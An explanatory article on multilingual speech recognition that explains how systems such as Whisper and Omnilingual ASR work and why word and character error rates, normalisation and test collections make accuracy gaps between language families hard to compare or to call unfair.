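# Unequal accuracy of multilingual speech recognition across language families, and whether it is unfair

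## What is multilingual speech recognition, and what is a language family?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) uses a computer to convert recorded speech into written text. Online video captions, phone dictation and voice assistants all depend on it. Early recognisers handled one language each, most often English. A multilingual recogniser is a single model that transcribes many languages. The best-known system of 2022 covers about a hundred, and the largest one of 2025 covers more than 1,600. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages still have no recogniser, and accuracy varies widely among those that do. The same model may get about one word in twenty wrong in Spanish but make more errors in Mongolian than there are words spoken. These differences partly follow language families, so researchers have asked what causes them and whether they are unfair.

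### From sound to text

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage of it. Suppose someone says the German sentence "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") into a phone. The recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, 16,000 per second after resampling. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. Every 10 milliseconds, the software takes a 25-millisecond window of the signal and computes how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A 30-second spectrogram has 3,000 columns, one for each step.

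The encoder, a large neural network, converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on the whole segment, not just its own slice, so the numbers for the "ch" in "nächstes" can reflect the vowel before it. Training determines what the numbers represent, rather than an engineer.

The decoder produces text one token (a character or short string of characters) at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Whisper first outputs a token for the language, then one that selects transcription or translation, and then the words. Because the decoder relies partly on its own earlier output, the text can stop matching the audio. Radford and colleagues report some transcripts that repeat a phrase over and over and others that are unrelated to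 the recording. Other systems have a much simpler decoder, a single layer that maps each vector to a character. Engineers train it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which doesn't require matching sounds to letters beforehand.

### Why one model can serve many languages

A recogniser needs examples of speech with matching text, which are scarce. Manual transcription is slow and expensive, and existing transcripts are hard to find for less widely used languages (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Google USM*). Recordings without transcripts, however, are practically unlimited, so many large systems learn in two stages.

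Pre-training uses audio alone. In the version that Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, use, the software hides random stretches of a recording, and the network has to pick out the true content of each hidden moment from a line-up that also contains 100 distractors from elsewhere in the same recording. For a hidden moment *t*, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t))}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q}))}$$

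where $c_t$ is the network's output at that moment, $q_t$ is a code for the true content, the sum runs over the true code and the distractors, and sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The loss is small when the output resembles the true code far more than it resembles the others. A network with no preference among the 101 candidates would have a loss of log 101, about 4.6. To get below that it has to pick up regularities in how speech sounds follow one another, and nobody has to type a word for this to happen.

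Fine-tuning then adds a decoder and adjusts the model on transcribed speech. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on 12 million hours of untranscribed audio but fine-tuned a general recogniser on only 90,000 hours with human transcripts. Unlike the other large systems, Whisper skipped the audio-only stage. Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings that already had some sort of transcript on the internet.

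Sharing a model makes sense because human vocal tracts are alike and many sounds recur across languages, so what the encoder extracts from one language can be useful for another. Keren and colleagues trained a recogniser without 32 of their languages, then tested it on them. It made about one error for every four characters, which is poor but shows that some of what it had learned carried over to the new languages. Sharing can also reduce accuracy. Radford and colleagues compared English-only models with models trained on many languages and tasks, using the same amount of computation on English for both. The small shared models did worse than English-only models of the same size, while the largest did better. That comparison covered only English, which has by far the most data, so it doesn't show how much a language with little data gains from sharing.

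### Scoring a transcript

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). A program compares the system's output with a reference transcript, the human-made text that counts as correct, and finds the smallest set of changes that accounts for the difference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters instead of words.

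German was one of the languages that Keren and colleagues left out of training. Their model with a CTC decoder transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" as "vas comt als nekstes". Three of the four words are wrong, so the WER is 75%. In the first two words, *w* became *v*, *k* became *c*, and one *m* is missing. In the last word, *ä* became *e*, *c* became *k*, and *h* is missing. These six errors against 19 letters give a CER of 32%. This count leaves out spaces, which some scorers include.

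| Model | Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC decoder | vas comt als nekstes | 75% | 32% |
| Transformer decoder | vas komt als nekstes | 75% | 26% |
| Transformer decoder, given a few German examples | was komt als nächstes | 25% | 5% |

The WER does not reflect the difference between the top two outputs. Neither rate directly measures usefulness. A German speaker who reads "vas komt als nekstes" aloud will understand it at once, even though its WER is 75%.

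Insertions can push the WER past 100%. If a model gets all four words right but then repeats "nächstes" five more times, it has made five insertions against four reference words, so the WER is 125%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, because every missing word counts as a deletion. Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 128.4% for Whisper large-v2 on Mongolian, which is worse than an empty transcript would have scored.

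Word error rate (WER) relies on spaces to separate words. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, Radford and colleagues put a space between all characters before scoring, so the WER is in effect a character error rate (CER). This is one reason error rates are hard to compare across languages.

### The systems and the tests

Most of the evidence on gaps between languages comes from a handful of systems. Whisper supports 99 languages and exists in several sizes and versions, whose results can differ a great deal. Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) is a family of models from Meta. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes its recogniser for 1,107 languages, trained largely on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), developed by Zhang and colleagues, covers more than 100 languages, but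 Google has not released it, so outsiders have to rely on the published scores. SeamlessM4T, also from Meta, is mainly a translation model, but it also recognises speech in 96 languages, according to *SeamlessM4T* (2023). A later account appeared in *Nature* as *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025). Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser had covered, and can attempt a new language from a few recorded examples.

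There are even fewer test collections. For *FLEURS* (2022), Conneau, Ma and colleagues had native speakers of 102 languages read aloud translations of the same 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia. The content is therefore constant across languages, but the recordings contain no spontaneous speech. Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers. Mozilla's *Release live* (2025) reported 289 languages and 38,932 hours of scripted speech in December 2025, and Mozilla's *Release live* for version 26.0 reported another 598 hours. Radford and colleagues used version 9 and Keren and colleagues used version 22, so their scores are not based on the same set of recordings.

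*ML-SUPERB 2.0* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that combines 15 existing datasets in 142 languages. It uses character error rate (CER) and reports the result for the language with the highest rate alongside the average, which few benchmarks do. *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on this benchmark that tested 149 languages and a further 93 accents and dialects.

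### Sounds, writing and descent

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes words in a given language. For example, Hindi speakers tell *pal* ("moment") from *phal* ("fruit") by a puff of air after the *p*. English speakers make the same puff in "pin" but not in "spin", and it never changes a word's meaning. A language's phoneme inventory is its full set of phonemes, which ranges from about a dozen in some Pacific languages to more than a hundred in some languages of southern Africa. Tone is the use of pitch to distinguish words. In Mandarin, *ma* means "mother" with a high level pitch and "horse" with a low dipping pitch.

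A grapheme is a unit of a writing system, such as a letter or a Chinese character. Graphemes and phonemes match only loosely. English, for example, writes one sound with the two letters "sh". One language may also have more than one way of writing. Serbian has two alphabets, and Chen and colleagues found that FLEURS has Serbian transcripts in Latin letters while Common Voice has them in Cyrillic. They dropped Norwegian because it has two written standards and neither corresponds clearly to a way of speaking. Conversely, Hindi and Urdu sound much alike but use different scripts. Conneau and colleagues found that their baseline models transcribed many Urdu recordings in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A scoring program counts nearly every character of such a transcript as an error, even if each one stands for the right sound.

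A language family is a group of languages descended from a common ancestor. Spanish, Hindi, Russian and English belong to the Indo-European family, which descends from an unwritten language spoken several thousand years ago. Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam belong to the Dravidian family. The main evidence that languages are related is regular correspondence between their sounds. For example, English "father" and "foot" begin with *f* where Latin *pater* and *pes* begin with *p*.

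Language families group languages only by descent, so related languages can differ widely in sound and writing. Vietnamese and Khmer are both Austroasiatic, but Vietnamese has tones and uses the Latin alphabet, while standard Khmer has no tones and uses a script of Indian origin. Unrelated languages can also share features. Mandarin has tones, as Vietnamese does, though the two have no known relation. Linguists dispute some proposed families. Altaic would unite the Turkic, Mongolic and Tungusic languages, in some versions with Korean and Japanese, but most specialists now attribute the resemblances to long contact and borrowing, and treat the branches as separate families.

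Speech recognition studies that seem to group languages by family sometimes use other criteria. Keren and colleagues start from the families in Glottolog, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, but merge small families and isolated languages by general similarity to get 14 groups. Conneau and colleagues count 17 families in FLEURS but average their results by region, so Finnish, Hungarian and Maltese, none of them Indo-European, fall under Western Europe with French and German.

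### A gap, its cause and a verdict

Radford and colleagues measured Whisper large-v2's word error rate on Common Voice 9 at 5.6% for Spanish and 103.2% for Malayalam. Anyone with the model and the recordings can check this gap in scores.

Spanish is Indo-European and Malayalam is Dravidian, but that difference may not explain the gap in their error rates. Tamil, a close relative of Malayalam, had an error rate of 16.1%, 87 points lower than Malayalam's. Something more specific than language family must account for the difference between those two, perhaps the amount of transcribed speech, the script, the way the software splits it into tokens, or the scoring. We can't tell which from the error rates alone.

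Calling the gap unfair is a different kind of claim. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, define social bias as "systematic and unfair discrimination" based on socially salient characteristics, such as race, gender, accent and ability. Enough measurements could establish that the gap is systematic. To show that it is also unfair, someone has to argue that speakers of Malayalam, for example, are owed better service, and say who owes it to them.

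## Can error rates in different languages be compared?

Error rates in different languages can be compared only roughly. The word error rate (WER) counts errors per word, but a word in one language may hold as much as a whole phrase in another. The character error rate (CER) has a similar weakness, because a character may stand for one sound or for several. Scoring programs also ignore some spelling differences, and they ignore more of the harmless ones in English than in most other languages. Some of these distortions make the gaps between languages look larger than they are, and others make them look smaller.

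### Long words and missing spaces

Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, builds long words by adding suffixes. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (Taguchi and Chiang, 2024) gives the example *tanışqanıbızğa*, which means "to our getting to know each other". If a recogniser gets one letter wrong, the WER is 100% for the Tatar word but 14% for the English phrase, because only one of the phrase's seven words is wrong.

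Word length alone can make a large difference. Suppose a recogniser gets each letter wrong with probability *c*, independently of the others. A word of *m* letters is right only if every letter is right, so the chance of a wrong word is

$$1 - (1 - c)^m$$

If each letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the word error rate (WER) is about 19% when all words have four letters and 46% when they all have twelve. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap, but a language with longer words will still usually have a higher WER at the same letter accuracy.

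Most researchers use the CER instead for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which have no spaces between words. *Common Voice* (2019), the paper on Mozilla's collection of recordings, recommends the CER for Mandarin and also for Turkish and Chukchi, which do have spaces but build long words.

Even where writers use spaces, they may disagree about where to put them. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives a five-word Māori sentence in which the word for "computer" can be written *rorohiko* or *roro hiko*. Both are correct, but scoring one version against the other gives a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, languages in which spacing is often inconsistent. It therefore reports a CER that ignores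 spaces alongside the WER.

In *OpenWER*, Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) measured how much spacing affects WER in 52 languages. They transcribed Common Voice recordings with Whisper and SeamlessM4T, then scored the results with a program that can match two adjacent words to one joined word. Allowing these matches lowered the average WER from 27.7% to 25.3%, with reductions ranging from 0.1% to 20% across languages. The program has no dictionary, so it also accepts "setup" for "set up", although the first is a noun and the second a verb.

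### What scoring programs ignore

Before scoring, a program usually normalises both texts, rewriting them in a standard form so that trivial differences don't count as errors. Most researchers use the code that OpenAI published with Whisper. For English, it removes capitals and punctuation, expands contractions, converts British spellings to American ones and turns number words into digits. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that it does little more than remove capitals and punctuation for other languages. As a result, splitting a Malayalam compound in a different but equally acceptable way counts as an error, while writing "color" for "colour" in English does not.

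Writing numbers as digits or as words can change the error rate. Written out, 1984 is one word in German, three in English after normalisation, four in Polish, five in Spanish and six in French. Kacprzak and Fraś compared two correct transcripts of the same speeches in the Polish parliament, one with digits and one with number words, and found a WER of about 2.2% between them. Number formats can also change which system appears better. On Polish recordings from the European Parliament, with number words in the reference, Whisper had a WER of 7.85%, against 7.52% when the researchers prompted it to spell numbers out. After they converted the numbers in the reference and Whisper's output to digits, the WER was 6.97% without the prompt and 7.23% with it.

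Whisper's basic normaliser causes a more serious problem in Indic scripts such as Devanagari, Tamil and Malayalam. In these scripts, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to the consonant's letter. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, classes these vowel signs as "marks", and the normaliser replaces every mark with a space. Finnish *ä* is unaffected because the normaliser first merges the letter and its dots into a single character, which Unicode classes as a letter.

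The Hindi sentence *yah ek udāharaṇ hai* ("this is an example") has four words. The normaliser splits the third word in two by removing its long *ā*, and also removes the vowel from *hai*. If a recogniser writes *ho* instead of *hai*, both become a bare *h* and the error isn't counted. The split also adds a word to the reference, so each remaining error raises the error rate by less.

*What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) measured the effect on FLEURS, using a small Whisper model and versions of it that developers had fine-tuned for each language.

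| Language | Fall in WER, original model | Fall in WER, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Hindi | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

The English and Finnish reductions are about what removing capitals and punctuation should produce, but most of the reduction in the three Indian languages comes from damage to the text. According to Manohar and colleagues, Meta used the same routine to evaluate MMS and SeamlessM4T. Whisper's own published scores have the same flaw, so the 16.1% WER for Tamil in the previous section ignores wrong vowel signs. This distortion makes error rates in Indian languages look closer to those in European languages than they are.

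Some researchers now keep the marks when scoring. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, does so for 50 languages in 11 writing systems. He also caps each recording's error rate at 100%, so that a model that repeats a phrase twenty times is not penalized for every repetition. Without the cap, a few such loops could raise a language's error rate by tens of percentage points.

The choice of scoring program can matter as much as the choice of model. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored the same transcripts three ways. The average word error rate was 43.4% with the popular scoring library JiWER, 39.6% with Whisper's normaliser and 35.7% with their own program. For one language, the error rates from JiWER and their program differed by 41.4 percentage points.

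### Characters of unequal size

Counting errors by character avoids having to define a word, which is why Zolkepli uses the CER as his main measure. His best model has a CER of 9.5% and a WER of 34.4%. Researchers still rely mainly on these two rates, according to *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the CER is closer to human judgement than the WER. Thennal D K and colleagues took 50 recordings in each of English, Malayalam and Arabic, transcribed each with four systems, and had 20 people per language rate the results. They compared the human ranking of each recording's four transcripts with the rankings by WER and CER. The average rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was higher for the CER in every language: 0.75 against 0.70 in English, 0.51 against 0.47 in Malayalam,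 and 0.46 against 0.41 in Arabic.

This supports using the CER to choose between systems for one language. It doesn't show that the CER is comparable between languages, because every rater compared transcripts of the same recording. A transcript with a CER of 10% might be easier or harder to read in Malayalam than in English, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

Character error rates (CERs) may not be comparable across languages, partly because a character can be a single letter or a whole syllable. Korean writing groups letters into blocks, one for each syllable. The word for the Korean language, 한국어, has three blocks made up of eight letters. If a recogniser gets one letter of this word wrong, the CER is 33% when the program counts blocks and 12.5% when it counts letters, even though the text is the same.

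Counting errors in smaller units can almost eliminate a gap in error rates between languages. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained recognisers for English and for Yoruba, a tonal language of Nigeria. They computed a feature error rate, which gives partial credit for a sound that is nearly right, such as a *b* in place of a *p*, which is wrong only in its voicing.

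| Measure | English | Yoruba | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 51.1% | 78.8% | 27.7 points |
| CER | 16.7% | 30.5% | 13.8 points |
| Feature error rate | 14.4% | 15.1% | 0.7 points |

The table shows that the recogniser has less trouble with Yoruba consonants and vowels than the WER suggests. It doesn't show that the two recognisers are about equally good. The Yoruba model got 37% of tones wrong, and tone distinguishes many Yoruba words. A recogniser can get most of a sound's features right and still produce the wrong word.

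### Errors per second

Taguchi and Chiang propose measuring errors against time instead of text. A second of speech lasts as long in Korean as in English, however people write it down. Their measure, calibrated errors per second (CEPS), depends on three assumptions:

- All languages convey the same amount of information per second.
- The reference transcript consists of *n* slices, such as characters, which all last τ seconds.
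- Errors happen at single moments, independently, at an average rate of λ per second. The number of errors in a slice then follows a Poisson distribution.

Under the last assumption, the probability of *k* errors in one slice is

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^k e^{-\lambda\tau}}{k!}$$

A scoring program can tell that a character is wrong, but not whether one error or several happened during it. It can therefore only separate slices with no errors, which have probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, from slices with at least one, which have probability $1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$. If *p* is the share of slices that are wrong, the log-likelihood of the result is

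$$L(\lambda) = pn \log(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}) - (1-p)n\lambda\tau$$

The best estimate of λ is the value that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{-\lambda\tau} = 1 - p$: the expected share of correct slices has to equal the observed share. Solving for λ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This is close to *p*/τ, the number of wrong slices per second, when few slices are wrong. It rises further above *p*/τ as more slices are wrong, because it accounts for slices that contain more than one error. The correction adds about 5% at *p* = 10% and about 53% at *p* = 60%.

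Taguchi and Chiang tried this on Korean by fine-tuning one model to write syllable blocks and another to write separate letters, with the same amount of training speech for each. The last column below is calculated from the other two by rearranging the formula.

| Korean writing | CER | CEPS | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable blocks | 28.21% | 2.63 | 0.126 seconds |
| Separate letters | 16.72% | 3.23 | 0.057 seconds |

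The model that writes letters is much better than the block model by CER but somewhat worse by CEPS. A block lasts about 2.2 times as long as a letter, so there is more time for an error to occur in it. If the block model made errors at the letter model's rate per second, the formula predicts that it would get about 33% of blocks wrong. It actually got 28% wrong.

The block model may have made fewer mistakes, but the reversal could also come from the Poisson assumption, because clustered errors affect blocks and letters differently. Suppose there are ten blocks of two letters, each letter lasts 0.06 seconds, and four letters are wrong. For letters, *p* is 20% and the CEPS is 3.7. If the four errors fall in four different blocks, *p* for blocks is 40% and the CEPS is 4.3. If they fill two blocks, *p* for blocks is 20% and the CEPS is 1.9, even though the number of wrong letters is the same.

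Clustering of this kind is likely, since a recogniser that mistakes one word for another gets several neighbouring letters wrong. A cleaner test would take a single model's output, split its blocks into letters by rule, and compute CEPS on both versions. Because the mistakes would be identical, any difference between the two scores would come from the formula.

A recogniser's errors can also be correlated across recordings of the same person, as Liu and Peng (2019) point out in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*. Suppose everyone speaks at the same rate, and a model gets every character right for half the speakers and half the characters wrong for the others. Pooling all the speech gives a CEPS 17% lower than averaging the speakers' individual scores.

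The formula also fails for very poor transcripts. Slides by Taguchi (2024), *NLP Colloquium Sep. 11, 2024 Taguchi*, confirm that *p* is the CER in practice. Like the WER, the CER can reach or exceed 100%, and the formula then gives no finite value. CEPS therefore cannot be calculated for some of the languages that recognisers transcribe worst.

### Do all languages convey information equally fast?

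The assumption of equal information per second comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts in 17 languages. For each language, they multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. Languages with less information per syllable had faster speakers. The average information rate was 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10.

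So the rates are similar, but not the same. In the researchers' statistical model, languages typically differ from the average by 3.1 bits per second, or about 8%. A language that far above the average conveys 17% more per second than one that far below it. Small differences in CEPS therefore mean little. Taguchi and Chiang's French and Swedish models, at 2.79 and 2.71, are too close to rank. Their Arabic model, at 4.78, has about eight times the CEPS of their English one, at 0.58, and no plausible difference in information rate could account for that. (The English recordings were audiobooks and the Arabic ones came from volunteers, which may explain some of it.)

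The sample is another limitation. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) includes no language native to India or Africa, so nobody has checked the assumption for the Dravidian family or for Yoruba and its relatives. All the speech was also read aloud, and Coupé and colleagues expect the pattern to weaken in informal conversation, where listeners rely more on context.

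The figure of 39 bits per second also depends on how well the researchers' model, which uses only the preceding syllable, predicts speech. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, estimated the rate for English audiobooks with several language models. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous two gave 31 bits per second, and a small neural network gave 28. A far larger model, which used spelling instead of sounds, gave about 25. Better prediction might lower the estimate more in some languages than in others, so rates that are equal under the one-syllable model might differ under a better one. Kamper tested only English.

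CEPS is still useful as a check on the CER. If two scripts differ greatly in CER but hardly at all in CEPS, the size of their characters is a likely reason. But the assumptions behind CEPS are too rough for exact comparisons between languages.

### When more than one spelling is right

Neither the CER nor CEPS accounts for words that have several correct spellings. Thennal D K and colleagues give an example of a Chinese sentence whose simplified and traditional forms differ by a CER of 37.5%. The problem is pervasive in Indian languages, where writers may split or join compounds and spell suffixes in more than one way, and the many English words in everyday speech may have no settled spelling.

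Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, measured how much human transcripts of the same speech differ. They used IndicVoices, a collection of human-transcribed recordings in 22 Indian languages from four families. They ran the recordings through NVIDIA's Canary model, which they had fine-tuned on Indian speech, and asked experienced transcribers to correct its output. The corrected transcripts had an average word error rate (WER) of 20.4% when scored against the original human ones.

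A careful human transcriber could therefore score worse than many published recognisers. Spelling accounts for only part of the 20.4%, as the researchers also found human mistakes and unclear audio that allowed more than one reading. The transcribers started from Canary's output and kept any spelling they found acceptable, so two people working independently might have differed by a larger or smaller amount.

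One remedy is to collect several reference transcripts of each recording, score the output against each, and keep the lowest WER. This is expensive, and a few transcripts can't cover every correct spelling combination. A sentence with ten words that each have two correct spellings has 1,024 correct transcripts.

Bhogale and colleagues instead list the alternatives for each word. Their orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER) accepts any of them. The method has three steps:

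1. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a whole transcript, because the valid ways to split or join words can depend on context. The prompt lists the types of variation, with examples: vowel signs, loanwords, compounds, regional pronunciations, joined consonants, sound changes where words meet, and numbers. The model returns a set of alternatives for each word or short run of words.
2. Native speakers, 61 in all, add missing alternatives and delete wrong ones. This takes 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as transcribing it by hand. The final lists have between 1.3 and 3.2 variants per word, depending on the language.
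3. A program finds the path through the sets that needs the fewest changes to match the recogniser's output.

In an English example from the study, the reference contains the sets [passbook, pass book] and [catalogue, catalog]. A recogniser may write "pass book" and "catalogue" without penalty. Formally, let $D(l, j)$ be the smallest number of changes needed to match the first *l* sets to the first *j* words of the output. Then

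$$D(l, j) = \min_{i \le j,\; v \in V_l} \left[ D(l-1, i) + d(v, P_{i+1 \ldots j}) \right]$$

where $V_l$ is the set of alternatives at position *l*, *d* is the ordinary word-level edit distance, and $P_{i+1 \ldots j}$ is the stretch of output that the program tries to match to alternative *v*. Because *v* may contain one word or two, the program can handle splits and joins.

These are the results for Canary in the 11 languages that the study reports separately:

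| Language | Family or branch | WER | OIWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | Dravidian | 30.1% | 16.0% |
| Tamil | Dravidian | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 24.3% | 16.6% |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 22.9% | 13.7% |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | 19.7% | 11.4% |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 14.6% | 9.7% |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | 11.2% | 7.7% |
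| Punjabi | Indo-Aryan | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Urdu | Indo-Aryan | 5.4% | 3.0% |

The gap between Malayalam and Hindi shrinks from 16.9 points by WER to 7.1 by OIWER, so more than half of it came from penalties for acceptable spellings. The gap between the language families also shrinks, but by a smaller proportion. The four Dravidian languages average 26.1% WER, and the seven languages from Indo-Aryan, the branch of Indo-European that includes Hindi, average 12.4%, a gap of 13.7 points. By OIWER the averages are 15.9% and 8.1%, a gap of 7.8 points.

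The relative gap has still changed little, since Canary makes about twice as many errors per word in the Dravidian languages by either measure. Spelling accounts for much less of the gap when the recogniser is poor. For the weakest of the six systems in the study, the difference between Malayalam and Hindi falls only from 25.3 points to 22.9, because most of its errors would count as errors under any spelling.

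The new figures call for some caution because a longer list of variants gives a recogniser more chances to match by luck, and some languages have longer lists than others. Gemini was also one of the systems under test, and the spellings it tends to produce may be more likely to appear on lists it drafted. On average, it trails Canary by 18.1 points on WER and 11.5 points on OIWER. Human checking should limit any advantage, but Bhogale and colleagues did not try lists from a different language model.

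OIWER doesn't remove every false penalty either. When the researchers scored Canary against transcripts that people had corrected, the error rate was on average another 6.9 points below the OIWER. The gap was 1.5 points for Malayalam and especially large for Telugu and Konkani. The researchers attribute the gap to recordings that are ambiguous without more context. Some of it may instead come from the method, since a person correcting a transcript can easily accept a doubtful word already on the screen.

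### Reading a transcript and correcting it

Bhogale and colleagues also object that the CER understates the work of correcting a text. They write that on keyboards for Indian scripts, one wrong character can force the user to retype the whole word. A Malayalam transcript with a CER of 5% may therefore need almost as much correction as its much higher WER suggests.

They did not time anyone, so the size of the effect is unknown. The human ratings that favour the CER don't refute the objection, because the raters judged how well a transcript conveyed the speech, without a particular use in mind. The ratings and the objection can both be valid, since someone reading captions can often understand a word despite a wrong character, while someone who has to send a dictated letter must find and fix the error.

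The second person cares about the number of words to fix, which a percentage doesn't give. In IndicVoices, Hindi recordings contain about 18 words on average and Malayalam ones about 11. By OIWER, Canary therefore makes about 1.6 errors in an average Hindi recording and 1.8 in an average Malayalam one. If the recordings are about equally long in the two languages, their speakers have nearly the same number of corrections to make per minute of dictation, even though the Malayalam error rate is almost twice the Hindi rate. The Malayalam words would take longer to retype.

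## How far apart are language families on standard tests?

Published gaps between language families range from a few percentage points to more than fifty, and the ranking of families changes from test to test. Dravidian languages do slightly better than Indo-European ones in the largest comparison, but worse than every other family in a smaller one. Much of the disagreement comes from which languages represent each family and what kind of recording the researchers use.

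### Fourteen groupings of 1,570 languages

Keren and colleagues ran the largest version of Omnilingual ASR on test recordings in 1,570 languages. They averaged the character error rates (CERs) of the languages in each of their 14 groupings, so a language with a thousand speakers gets the same weight as Hindi. They also counted the languages with a CER of at most 10%.

| Grouping | Languages | Mean CER | Share of languages at or below 10% |
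|---|---|---|---|
| Afro-Asiatic | 92 | 11.8% | 66% |
| Atlantic-Congo | 389 | 9.3% | 72% |
| Indo-European | 209 | 9.1% | 74% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 65 | 8.2% | 80% |
| Mesoamerica | 159 | 7.8% | 72% |
| Dravidian | 22 | 7.3% | 82% |
| New Guinea | 77 | 5.5% | 82% |
| Austroasiatic | 35 | 5.4% | 89% |
| Austronesian | 239 | 5.1% | 81% |
| North America | 42 | 4.8% | 88% |
| Nilo-Saharan | 56 | 4.4% | 89% |
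| Caucasus | 35 | 3.9% | 100% |
| Amazon basin | 83 | 2.0% | 99% |
| Andes | 67 | 2.0% | 99% |

Afro-Asiatic includes Arabic, Hebrew and Hausa, and Atlantic-Congo includes Swahili, Yoruba and hundreds of other African languages. The Amazon basin category groups several small families rather than a single one. The figures are for the November 2025 models; Keren and colleagues released more accurate models a month later.

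Indo-European has the third-highest average error rate in the table, more than four times the average for the Amazon basin, whose languages have few speakers and little presence online.

### Why does the Amazon basin beat Indo-European?

The test recordings probably explain most of the gap between families. The language groupings draw on several collections of recordings, and the system's accuracy differs greatly between collections. The character error rates (CERs) below are for a baseline version of the model, which Keren and colleagues trained without 32 of their languages. These rates cover only languages that the baseline was trained on.

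| Test collection | Material | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | Audiobooks in eight languages | 2.7% |
| MMS-Lab | Readings of the New Testament | 2.9% |
| FLEURS | Sentences from Wikipedia, read aloud | 7.6% |
| Common Voice 22 | Recordings by volunteers | 15.5% |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | Spontaneous answers to open questions | 20.3% |

MMS-Lab has by far the most languages, 1,143 in these tests. Pratap and colleagues built it to train their own recogniser, and a model trained on one part of it will do well on the rest. Nearly every recording has a single speaker, so in a language with only one recording the test voice is also the training voice. The training and test text also come from the same book. Before dividing the collection into training and test portions, Pratap and colleagues removed many of the hardest verses. For each language, they trained a recogniser on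 half of the material, had it transcribe the other half, and kept only the verses it transcribed acceptably.

The MMS-Lab readings are not especially easy for other systems. Whisper large-v3 had a CER of 30.9% on MMS-Lab in 66 languages and 22.6% on FLEURS in 81. The largest Omnilingual model had CERs of 1.0% and 5.6% on the same sets, respectively, so its advantage on MMS-Lab depends heavily on having trained on similar recordings.

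The new recordings differ in almost every respect. Keren and colleagues aimed for ten speakers per language, who talked freely and often in noisy places. Part of the gap between 2.9% and 20.3% must come from the languages themselves, since most languages in the new collection appear in no other. But a model trained only on older collections got 39.5% of characters wrong in the new recordings of 13 languages for which those collections already had training speech.

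Differences in test material could produce the whole gap between the Amazon basin and Indo-European. Suppose a system has a CER of 2% on New Testament readings and 20% on spontaneous speech in both groupings. If every language in one grouping is tested only on readings, that grouping's average is 2%. If 40% of the languages in the other are tested only on spontaneous speech and the rest only on readings, its average is 9.2%. These averages are almost exactly the published figures for the Amazon basin and Indo-European.

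Two other numbers fit this account. The model in the table of groupings averaged 1.9% on MMS-Lab, and the Amazon basin and the Andes both averaged 2.0%, as they would if nearly all their test recordings came from there. And if the 1,143 MMS-Lab languages averaged 1.9% overall, the remaining 427 would need to average about 21% to produce the overall mean of 7.1%. That is close to the baseline model's score on the new recordings. (The calculation is rough, because some MMS-Lab languages also have test recordings in harder collections.)

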